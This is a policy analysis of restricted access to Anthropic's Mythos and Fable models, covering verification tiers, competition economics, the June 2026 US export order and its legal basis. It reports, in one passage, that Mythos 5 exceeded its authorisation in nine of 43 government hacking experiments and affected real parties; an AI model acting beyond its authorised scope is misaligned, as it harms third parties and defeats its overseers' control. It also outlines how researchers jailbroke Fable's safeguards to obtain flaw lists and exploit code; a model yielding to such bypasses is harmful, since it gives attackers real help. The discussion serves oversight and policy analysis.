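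Anthropic also wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching what models like Mythos find. There is better evidence that the model saves labour. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, says one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems, covering 138 code repositories, in 12 days. It estimates that a larger team would have needed several months without the model. These figures are specific, but they are the company's account of its own work.

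### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same underlying model, as the technology news site VKTR explained in a comparison. Fable has extra safeguards, including the rerouting to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic lifts some of these for vetted users of Mythos. The company has repeated this arrangement with versions 5.1 and 5.2.

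The release came as a surprise. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that it came less than three months after Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As recently as 2 June, a week before the release, the company had written that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

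The two positions are more compatible than they seem. In the June text, Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. It gave up much of that precision in Fable 5. Anthropic later wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Fable made the model broadly available "while blocking dual-use cyber work", meaning work that helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic could release the model's other abilities because it had largely withheld its ability to do this work.

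The strength of the safeguards is less clear. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), Amazon and other companies reportedly warned the US government that the new models could be jailbroken, and the government then ordered a suspension of access that lasted for part of June. The warnings suggest that somebody had found a way past the safeguards, but they don't establish how much dangerous help the model then gave or whether an ordinary user could have done the same.

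There is a little more evidence about false alarms. Fable 5 reroutes requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, a report from a minor news site. Most people who use Fable are not working on security or biology, so the rate could be much higher for those who are. If such work makes up, say, a tenth of sessions, an overall rate just under 5% could mean that Fable diverts nearly half of those sessions.

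Anthropic loosened the filters for Opus 5, a later public model. SecurityWeek reported that the company expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. They let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code but still block scans of compiled programs, simulated break-ins and the writing of exploits. In the example of a million requests, an 85% cut would remove 9,333 of the 10,980 blocks. All of those could be among the 9,990 false alarms, so the cut need not let through any more attacks. But Anthropic may instead have accepted more missed attacks because it thought Opus 5 less dangerous, and the percentage alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

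In November Anthropic published test results for version 5.2 of both models. On a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to the tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The safeguards should lower Fable's score much more on the cybersecurity tests, but Anthropic gave only the Mythos score for those.

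The same results show how quickly a restricted model loses its lead. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September for vetted partners only, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's ordinary product line, beat it on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test when Anthropic ran Opus without safeguards. On the harder cybersecurity test, Opus scored 67.6% and Mythos 61.7%. Restricting Mythos 5.1 would therefore do little good if the safeguards on Opus 5.5 failed. Anthropic's restriction now depends less on which model a customer has than on which filters apply to the customer's account.

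Those filters can also be removed for one subject at a time. Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a Mythos-class model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber protections, according to VKTR. By November, Anthropic was running a verification program for life scientists alongside the one for security teams.

Users of Mythos models have to accept more monitoring in return for fewer filters. Anthropic keeps their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A security team's records may describe weaknesses in its employer's systems, and a public agency outside the United States would have to leave that information with an American company for a month. Anthropic's planned solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would store the data in the customer's own infrastructure and run automated monitoring there. Until it is available,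 some customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data can continue that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

### Three levels of verification

At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic promised a Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose legitimate work its new safeguards would block. The first version had a single level and did not include Mythos. Approval could be quick. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked its writer's security research one morning and Anthropic approved his application that afternoon.

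On 6 October, Anthropic replaced that version with the three tiers described in *Cyber Verification Program*. It moved the existing Glasswing members to the highest tier.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
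| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were running late | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. An independent bug hunter with a paid subscription, a passport and a phone camera can now apply for a kind of model that only about 50 organisations could use in April. The bug hunter won't get everything those organisations get, because the safeguards at the lowest tier still block writing exploits. Anthropic now mostly restricts particular uses of the model rather than access to it.

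The checks become stricter with each tier. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own testers must attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its staff's devices, limits outbound network traffic and runs background checks. It must name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. It must also prove that it has a security program, for example with a recognised certificate, and that its testers are competent. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify with a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference.

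These documents are good evidence that a firm is real and competent, but weaker evidence of its intentions, since a dishonest firm could have the same certificates. They still make it harder for impostors to get access, and they give Anthropic a named organisation to hold responsible. Anthropic also bans some uses at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, and can withdraw access at its sole discretion.

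Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission, and it must normally run the model itself and hand over finished work. It can also apply to build a defensive product around the model, as long as customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. As of early December, Anthropic was not accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely.

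The reasoning behind these rules dates from August, when Anthropic argued that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a specific result, such as a patch. It began running Claude Security, its code-scanning tool, on Mythos 5 for business customers who otherwise had no access to Mythos. The tool returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, and a person has to approve each patch. This is a sensible compromise, but an attacker could also use a list of flaws, so its safety depends a good deal on whether the customer owns the code.

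On 30 November Anthropic extended Mythos 5.2 to AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud that is reserved for sensitive American government work and operated by US citizens. Approved customers there can use Mythos on material covered by ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. An agency must still pass the verification program and meet other conditions. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic expects checking reported flaws to become the bottleneck and advised technology managers to set aside more staff for it.

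Developers can use vetting to judge whether a customer is trustworthy, but not to predict how the model will behave. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported on 43 experiments with Mythos 5's hacking ability. In nine of them the model went beyond what it was authorised to do and affected real people or organisations, according to 凤凰网. The user in those cases was a government laboratory, one of the most trustworthy customers a developer could have.

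### Access that Anthropic had not approved

The short list of organisations approved in April did not keep everyone else out. Just Security reported that at least one group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. This fits a VKTR headline that an unauthorised group reached the company's most dangerous model days after its launch. By June, according to Engadget, US officials were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. These accounts are all second-hand, and none establishes what the intruders did with the model. They do suggest that the intruders got in through someone else's valid access, which is hard for a list of approved organisations to prevent.

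Several rules of the current verification program are relevant to that problem, whether or not Anthropic wrote them in response to it. An organisation that hires outside testers can't share its access with them, because the testing firm has to apply in its own name. Access keys, the codes software uses to log in, must expire within seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in the two higher tiers, all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic planned to require phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access, the tier with the most users, from 15 December. Until then, that tier had the weakest protection against stolen passwords.

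### Choosing the winners

The criticism that restricted access gives developers too much power also applies to commercial competition, because some of the defenders they choose between are competitors. The early lists favoured large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, described Glasswing as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies. In April, OpenAI named 17 organisations as supporters of its program, including seven big American banks. Five of the 17 were also launch partners of Glasswing, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security vendors.

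An economic model by Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, examines when a developer would profit from such a choice. One provider sells access to its AI model to a number of companies that make applications, and also sells an application of its own. The quality of company i's application is

Q_i = α × q_i + (1 − α) × e_i

where q_i is the quality of the AI service the company receives, e_i is its own effort, and α is the weight of the AI in the result. Customers tend to choose better and cheaper applications. If one application falls behind, the others pick up some of its customers.

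Besanson then adds two variables for restricted models. The tier gap τ measures how far the restricted model is ahead of the one on general sale:

τ = (Q_top − Q_base) / Q_top

Here Q_top and Q_base are the two models' abilities on some set of benchmarks. The partner exclusivity κ is the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. He finds that the provider's gain from shutting out rivals rises with τ whenever some customers are excluded, and with κ whenever the restricted model is better.

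Suppose the provider and two rivals charge equal prices and each have a third of the market, and every customer buys from one of them. The restricted model adds 0.3 to an application's quality, in the units that customers weigh against price. Under Besanson's demand formula, if the provider shares the model with one rival, they each have about 36.5% of the market and the excluded rival drops to 27%. If the provider shares it with nobody, its own share rises to about 40% and each rival's falls to 30%. Besanson argues that this advantage lasts longer than one gained by giving rivals a slower service, because it continues for as long as the provider withholds the model.

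Besanson's proof includes the market share a provider gains by excluding another customer but omits the fees it could have charged that customer for the better model. Elsewhere in the same paper, lost fees restrain a provider from treating its rivals badly. A company that earns most of its money by selling access, as Besanson says Anthropic does, might lose more from exclusion than it gains.

He acknowledges that the result also depends on strong simplifications. His model has only one provider, and the rivals are all alike. In reality, a security vendor that Anthropic turned away could apply to OpenAI, which would reduce the harm, although a vendor that both turned away would be worse off than in his model.

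His figures for Glasswing are less reliable. He puts τ for cybersecurity at 0.25 to 0.40 and κ at 0.95, based on about 12 partners, which leaves out the 40 or more other organisations that had access from the start. His value for κ also doesn't follow from his definition. He reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so κ would be above 0.999 even with 200 participants. The correction hardly affects his conclusion, because with either value τ × κ exceeds 0.2, the level at which he thinks regulators should take an interest. But it exposes a weakness in the measure, since κ barely changed when Glasswing grew fourfold in June. κ also doesn't measure whether a security vendor's direct competitors got access, which is what matters to the vendor.

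The formula is also hard to apply to the Fable and Mythos pairs. Both names in a pair refer to the same underlying model, so comparing only the models would give a τ of zero, even though a customer without clearance gets less help with security work. A regulator using the formula would have to measure what users can still do with the safeguards in place.

Besanson argues that restricting access can benefit society, even if the provider also profits, when a general release would do great harm and the restriction prevents much of it. His rough estimate of the net effect in cybersecurity ranges from a loss of $5 billion a year to a gain of $5 billion, so it doesn't settle whether restriction is beneficial there. He would presume a restriction legitimate if the developer publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and states the conditions for a wider release. He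 thinks Glasswing met all three criteria in April.

The second condition seems doubtful. Besanson's evidence is that Anthropic admitted Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. This shows that Anthropic didn't shut out its most obvious rivals, but not that it admitted everyone with a comparable need. Organisations still without access spent two months lobbying, which suggests that it hadn't.

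Anthropic's conduct since then is the best reply to the charge. It expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and in October opened a tier to individuals. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, slightly less than the public Fable 5.1 cost in September. A company trying to profit from scarcity would hardly have cut its price by two thirds. In August Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

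Anthropic's other reply is that some applicants aren't ready. Teresa Carlson, who leads its public-sector business, said in September that some organisations were "not yet prepared to have the full capabilities" and recommended a gradual approach, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. The early partners were slow to patch what they found, which gives this argument some support. But Anthropic judges applicants' readiness while also selling them the product and increasingly competing with them.

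Claude Security, Anthropic's own code-scanning tool, is the clearest case of such competition. From 21 August, any business customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could use it to scan code with Mythos 5. Other security companies were still working with Anthropic to build the model into their own tools, and Anthropic described that work as at an early stage. This head start is close to what Besanson's model predicts, but it may have had an innocent cause, since a developer can check the safeguards of its own product faster than those of another company's. By December, other companies could apply to offer defensive products with Mythos, but they had to apply separately for each product and accept Anthropic's terms.

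When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right host for large security projects of this kind. Eight months later it was still choosing the users of its models itself, except for Specialized Access, where it reviews every application together with the US government. Even a European company that wants to test its own power grid at that level therefore needs a review involving the US government.

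## The US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from foreigners. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

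### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched the two models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Lutnick wrote that the company "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He didn't explain what danger he saw. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company turned off both models that night and left its others running, including Claude Opus 4.8.

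An administration official explained the order in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company had claimed it could jailbreak the model and that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent him twelve questions about its legal and factual basis. On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government over the order.

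On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. An annex to the letter listed more than 100 US organisations as partners. Commerce had weighed the risk that the model would be diverted to the wrong users and considered the safeguards adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the public model, remained unavailable.

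On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. According to Spencer Fane's lawyers, Anthropic announced the same day that it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of attempts. It promised to give the government early access to its frontier models and to provide computing power for joint research. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

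Lutnick also wrote that Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" and could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for either condition and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A customer planning to build a product on Fable therefore had no way to estimate how likely a second shutdown was.

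Access returned more slowly for some users than the news of 30 June suggested. Anthropic began gradually restoring Fable on 1 July, but Mythos 5 had clearance only for US organisations, according to a summary of the company's statement by MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Anthropic said it would work with the government to extend access to its other partners, in the US and abroad. Foreign members of Project Glasswing therefore had to wait longer than American ones.

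### The private letter and its legal basis

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it this authority, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, someone can export an item without sending it across a border. The letter covered several kinds of transfer, which HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists with their section numbers.

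| Transfer | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export (§ 734.13) | Sending or taking an item out of the United States | Anthropic copies the weights to a data centre in Ireland |
| Re-export (§ 734.14) | Sending it from one foreign country to another | Someone moves that copy from Ireland to Japan |
| In-country transfer (§ 734.16) | Passing it on within one foreign country | One Japanese company gives the copy to another |
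| Deemed export (§ 734.13(b)) | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | Anthropic lets a French engineer in San Francisco examine the weights |

A deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The law therefore treats the release to the French engineer in California as if Anthropic had sent the weights to France. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers companies not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic said publicly that the order covered "any foreign national", which is slightly too broad, because a French citizen with a US green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person.

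BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that adds it to a list. The Biden administration had written such a rule for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Lutnick used a quicker tool, an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to stop them from dealing with particular buyers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign buyer.

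Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which made clear that Lutnick had issued an "is informed" notice under § 744.22(b) of the regulations. He had also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of the 2018 act on interim controls for emerging technology, but neither provision fits the case well.

Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Lutnick used this section to restrict people of every nationality, and notes that he didn't name any military intelligence use that the models made possible. The best defence of his choice is that the section covers diversion. A Chinese agency might get access through a company in a friendly country instead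 of opening an account in its own name, and since Anthropic couldn't check who its users were, a ban on Chinese users alone would have been easy to evade. But on that reasoning BIS could use § 744.22 to stop worldwide sales of almost any online service that a spy might find useful.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act's emerging-technology section requires for identifying such technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026). He said there had been no interagency review and none was necessary, because "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. That explains why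 those departments didn't have to approve Commerce's letter, but not why Commerce could skip the separate process for identifying emerging technologies.

### Why Americans lost access too

A hosted service can roughly follow a rule about location. Each request comes from a network address that usually indicates a country, so the provider can refuse requests from countries the rule excludes, although some people disguise their location.

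A request doesn't show the user's citizenship. Suppose three colleagues in a Chicago office use Fable: a US citizen, a Mexican with permanent residence and a German on a work visa. Only the German is a foreign person, but all three connect from the same address, perhaps through the same company account. To exclude the German, Anthropic would have to check all three people's papers.

Anthropic would have had to do this for a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 50 million of them were foreign persons and an automated check wrongly cleared only one in a thousand, Anthropic would still have served 50,000 people in breach of the order, which carried civil and criminal penalties. Even that check would have taken far longer than 90 minutes to build.

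Business customers made this harder still. Many reach a model through an API, so Anthropic sees the customer's access key but not who is using it. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could breach the rules if a foreign employee used a sales tool or coding program that passed requests to Fable in the background. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, is a legal software company in San José. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A ban based on location would also have cut off those developers, but the company's staff in California would have kept their access.

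The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) observed that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. He thought it would eventually make it hard for American laboratories to hire the foreign experts they depend on.

In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number but can't trace software in the same way. This is a fair objection for software that people download, but a hosted model has an effective chokepoint in the developer's servers. Anthropic cut off the whole world in a few hours, though it had no way to cut off only some people.

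The compromise of 26 June avoided this problem because Lutnick's permission covered named organisations "and their foreign national" employees, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic then only had to check whether a customer was on the list, as it already did for Mythos. The same German in Chicago could use the model if her employer was listed. A similar rule on 12 June would have let many American organisations keep using Mythos during the two weeks they went without it, but it would not have helped Fable's ordinary users.

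### How serious was the jailbreak?

Nobody disputes that researchers got past some of Fable's safeguards. Gold traced the report of the bypass to Amazon in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, and Anthropic named Amazon's researchers on 30 June. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm that took the models off the market. Kessler refused to say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

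The sides disagree about what the jailbreak achieved. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Spencer Fane's later account, which falls between the two, the Amazon researchers had the model identify flaws and also produce code demonstrating how to exploit them. Anthropic's first statement did not mention exploit code. Such code is more worrying than a list of flaws because it shows an attacker how to use one, though code that demonstrates a minor flaw is still much less dangerous than a weapon.

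Anthropic also called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it worked only in specific circumstances. Before the launch, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected narrow jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It planned to make successful attacks either narrow or expensive, and to watch for them closely.

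The company's strongest evidence was its report that two weaker models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, had reproduced Amazon's results. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to another public model, and the order would have done little to stop that kind of attack.

This evidence is incomplete because Anthropic reproduced only what Amazon had demonstrated, and the technique may be capable of more. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a method that gets it to exploit an easy flaw might also get it to exploit a hard one that GPT-5.5 couldn't. A better test would use the jailbreak on difficult targets and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 without its filters. If the jailbroken Fable did almost as well, the government's alarm would have been justified, however trivial the first examples were. Kessler said that Commerce's Center for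 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles these assessments, so the government may have run such a test, but it has not published one.

The two sides also give different accounts of the days before the order. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be accurate, since Anthropic might well have refused to withdraw a new product over a fault that nobody had shown it in writing, and officials might well have read the refusal as carelessness. Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique in less than three weeks, so a fixed repair deadline might have achieved much the same result with less disruption.

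Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because no known safeguard is perfect. But a government could tolerate narrow jailbreaks in most models and hold the most dangerous ones to a stricter standard. Anthropic had come close to applying such a standard itself ten days before the order, when it called existing safeguards inadequate for a general release of a Mythos-class model.

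Some observers suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The suspicion is hard to dismiss, but it became less convincing later in June, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. That was a request, however, rather than an order backed by penalties like the one Anthropic received.

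Even if the jailbreak was serious, a ban on foreign users was an odd response. Fable was on public sale, so an American criminal could have used the same technique. The official who spoke to Axios wanted time for the government to strengthen its defences, which is a reason to pause the model for everybody. An export order can't directly require such a pause, and this one caused it only because Anthropic couldn't comply in any other way.

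Based on the published evidence, the government had good reason to demand a quick repair, but it has not shown that the danger justified removing both models worldwide at 90 minutes' notice.

### Is an answer an export?

When a user in Madrid sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's or its cloud partners' servers, and only an answer goes back. The order's legality depends largely on whether this exchange counts as exporting the model. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to extend export controls to both AI models and access to them.

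In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the arguments on both sides. The argument for the government's order is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A foreign intelligence service that can use the model to break into American networks may not care that it never received the model file.

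The wording of the rules favours the other side. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to an item isn't either, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover. Harvard Law Review argues that a Fable user is in much the same position as a cloud customer, because the user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

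In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the existing rules don't clearly cover such use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

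Commerce could reply that people with access to a model can use distillation to make a similar one of their own. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models this way.

The law review's answer is an analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Someone with the object code can, with effort, reconstruct some of the source, yet the rules expressly say that giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States isn't a deemed export. If handing over the whole working program isn't a deemed export, letting someone ask it questions shouldn't be one either. This argument is strong for users inside the United States but weaker for users abroad, because the exception applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code out of the country can still be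 an export. For users abroad, it has to rest on the fact that Anthropic doesn't send the model anywhere.

Under another theory Rozenshtein considers, the answers themselves are the controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items can include tools for cyberattacks. If a user in Madrid got instructions from Fable for building such a tool, Anthropic might have exported technology in the ordinary sense of the word. The theory clearly wouldn't cover answers unrelated to controlled items, such as recipes. It avoids the problem of release, because the user receives the answer.

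But it would justify a much narrower order than the one Lutnick signed. He restricted the two models by name and didn't mention particular kinds of answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone make. To defend a ban on all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous ones, which leads back to the dispute over the jailbreak.

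The legal case for the order is stronger for the model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself, and the law review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. Commerce could therefore have required a licence before Anthropic's foreign engineers worked directly with the weights. Such an order would have been much easier to defend in court, but it would not have restricted any ordinary user's access.

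### Free speech and the courts

The export regulations don't cover software that its maker has widely disseminated, and Harvard Law Review considers this exception a plausible defense for Anthropic. The exception reflects the importance of free access to information under the First Amendment. But Anthropic sold access to Fable widely without distributing the model itself. If the exception applies because so many people could use the model, that suggests using a hosted model amounts to receiving it, which Anthropic's defenders deny in the argument about exports.

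Legion made a different free-speech argument in its complaint, based on the Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many US sanctions. The amendment forbids the government from blocking "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualify. They may, but the amendment limits only the government's powers under that act, and Lutnick had relied on the export statute, which has no equivalent provision. The argument would matter more if the government had to rely on its sanctions powers to defend the order.

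Export orders are difficult to challenge in court. People usually contest a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows a court to strike it down as arbitrary. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's actions under it from most of that law, including the provisions on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion took this approach, arguing that the order went beyond what the export statute, the emergency-powers act and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

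The exemption makes some of the best-known complaints about the order less useful in court. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on how dangerous something is, so the evidence that GPT-5.5 could match Amazon's results would probably have done little to persuade them. An argument about what "export" means is more promising, because a court can resolve it by reading the statute and the rules.

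The order had gone to Anthropic, not Legion, and Anthropic chose to negotiate. It stayed out of Legion's case and told The Next Web that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic had been willing to sue the Pentagon earlier in the year, but negotiation was probably the faster way to get its models back. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which removed most of what a judge could have granted. The government therefore gave up its restriction without having to concede that it lacked the power to impose it. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

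### What allies lost

The order made no exception for allies. It cut off the UK AI Security Institute's access to both models while the institute was evaluating them, The Next Web reported. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it was one of the few outside bodies able to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

The European Commission reacted in measured terms, warning that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security. Chris McGuire, an expert on technology policy, pointed out in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that Canadians, like everyone else, could no longer use the models, while loopholes still let the chips used to make such models go to China. Axios reported that losing access weakened allies' ability to defend their networks.

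The immediate harm was probably limited. Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, examine the order's consequences for other countries in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). They accept that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which an organisation can fix without Mythos. They are more worried about what happens as defenders come to depend on frontier models. The United States had shown that it could withdraw access within hours, without notice, from allies as well as rivals.

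One remedy is to use models that nobody can switch off. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, says customers in Europe and Asia have begun looking for less erratic suppliers, and China's open-weight models are an obvious choice. In July the British and American institutes tested one of them, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack also given to Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

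An approved Glasswing partner would notice that difference, but an ordinary Fable customer abroad might not. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while ordinary customers use Fable with filters that block much security work. An open-weight model could be an adequate substitute for that work, even if it was worse at everything else.

Building a national equivalent is much harder. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. They advise smaller states to run models on their own infrastructure where they can, pool resources with their neighbours, and negotiate guarantees of access to American models. A guarantee from Anthropic would offer little protection, since the order overrode the company's commitments to its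 customers. Allies would need a guarantee from the US government, which had just reserved the right to impose the order again.

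## Government review before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to cooperate with the government by showing it their most capable models before release and choosing the first outside users jointly with it. Over the summer, officials built a review process on that basis, which now influences who gets new American models first. The government has kept almost all of the rules for this process secret.

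### The order of 2 June 2026

A draft from May gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. Trump pulled the draft on 21 May. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, writes that he reportedly worried it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. The version he signed allows up to 30 days.

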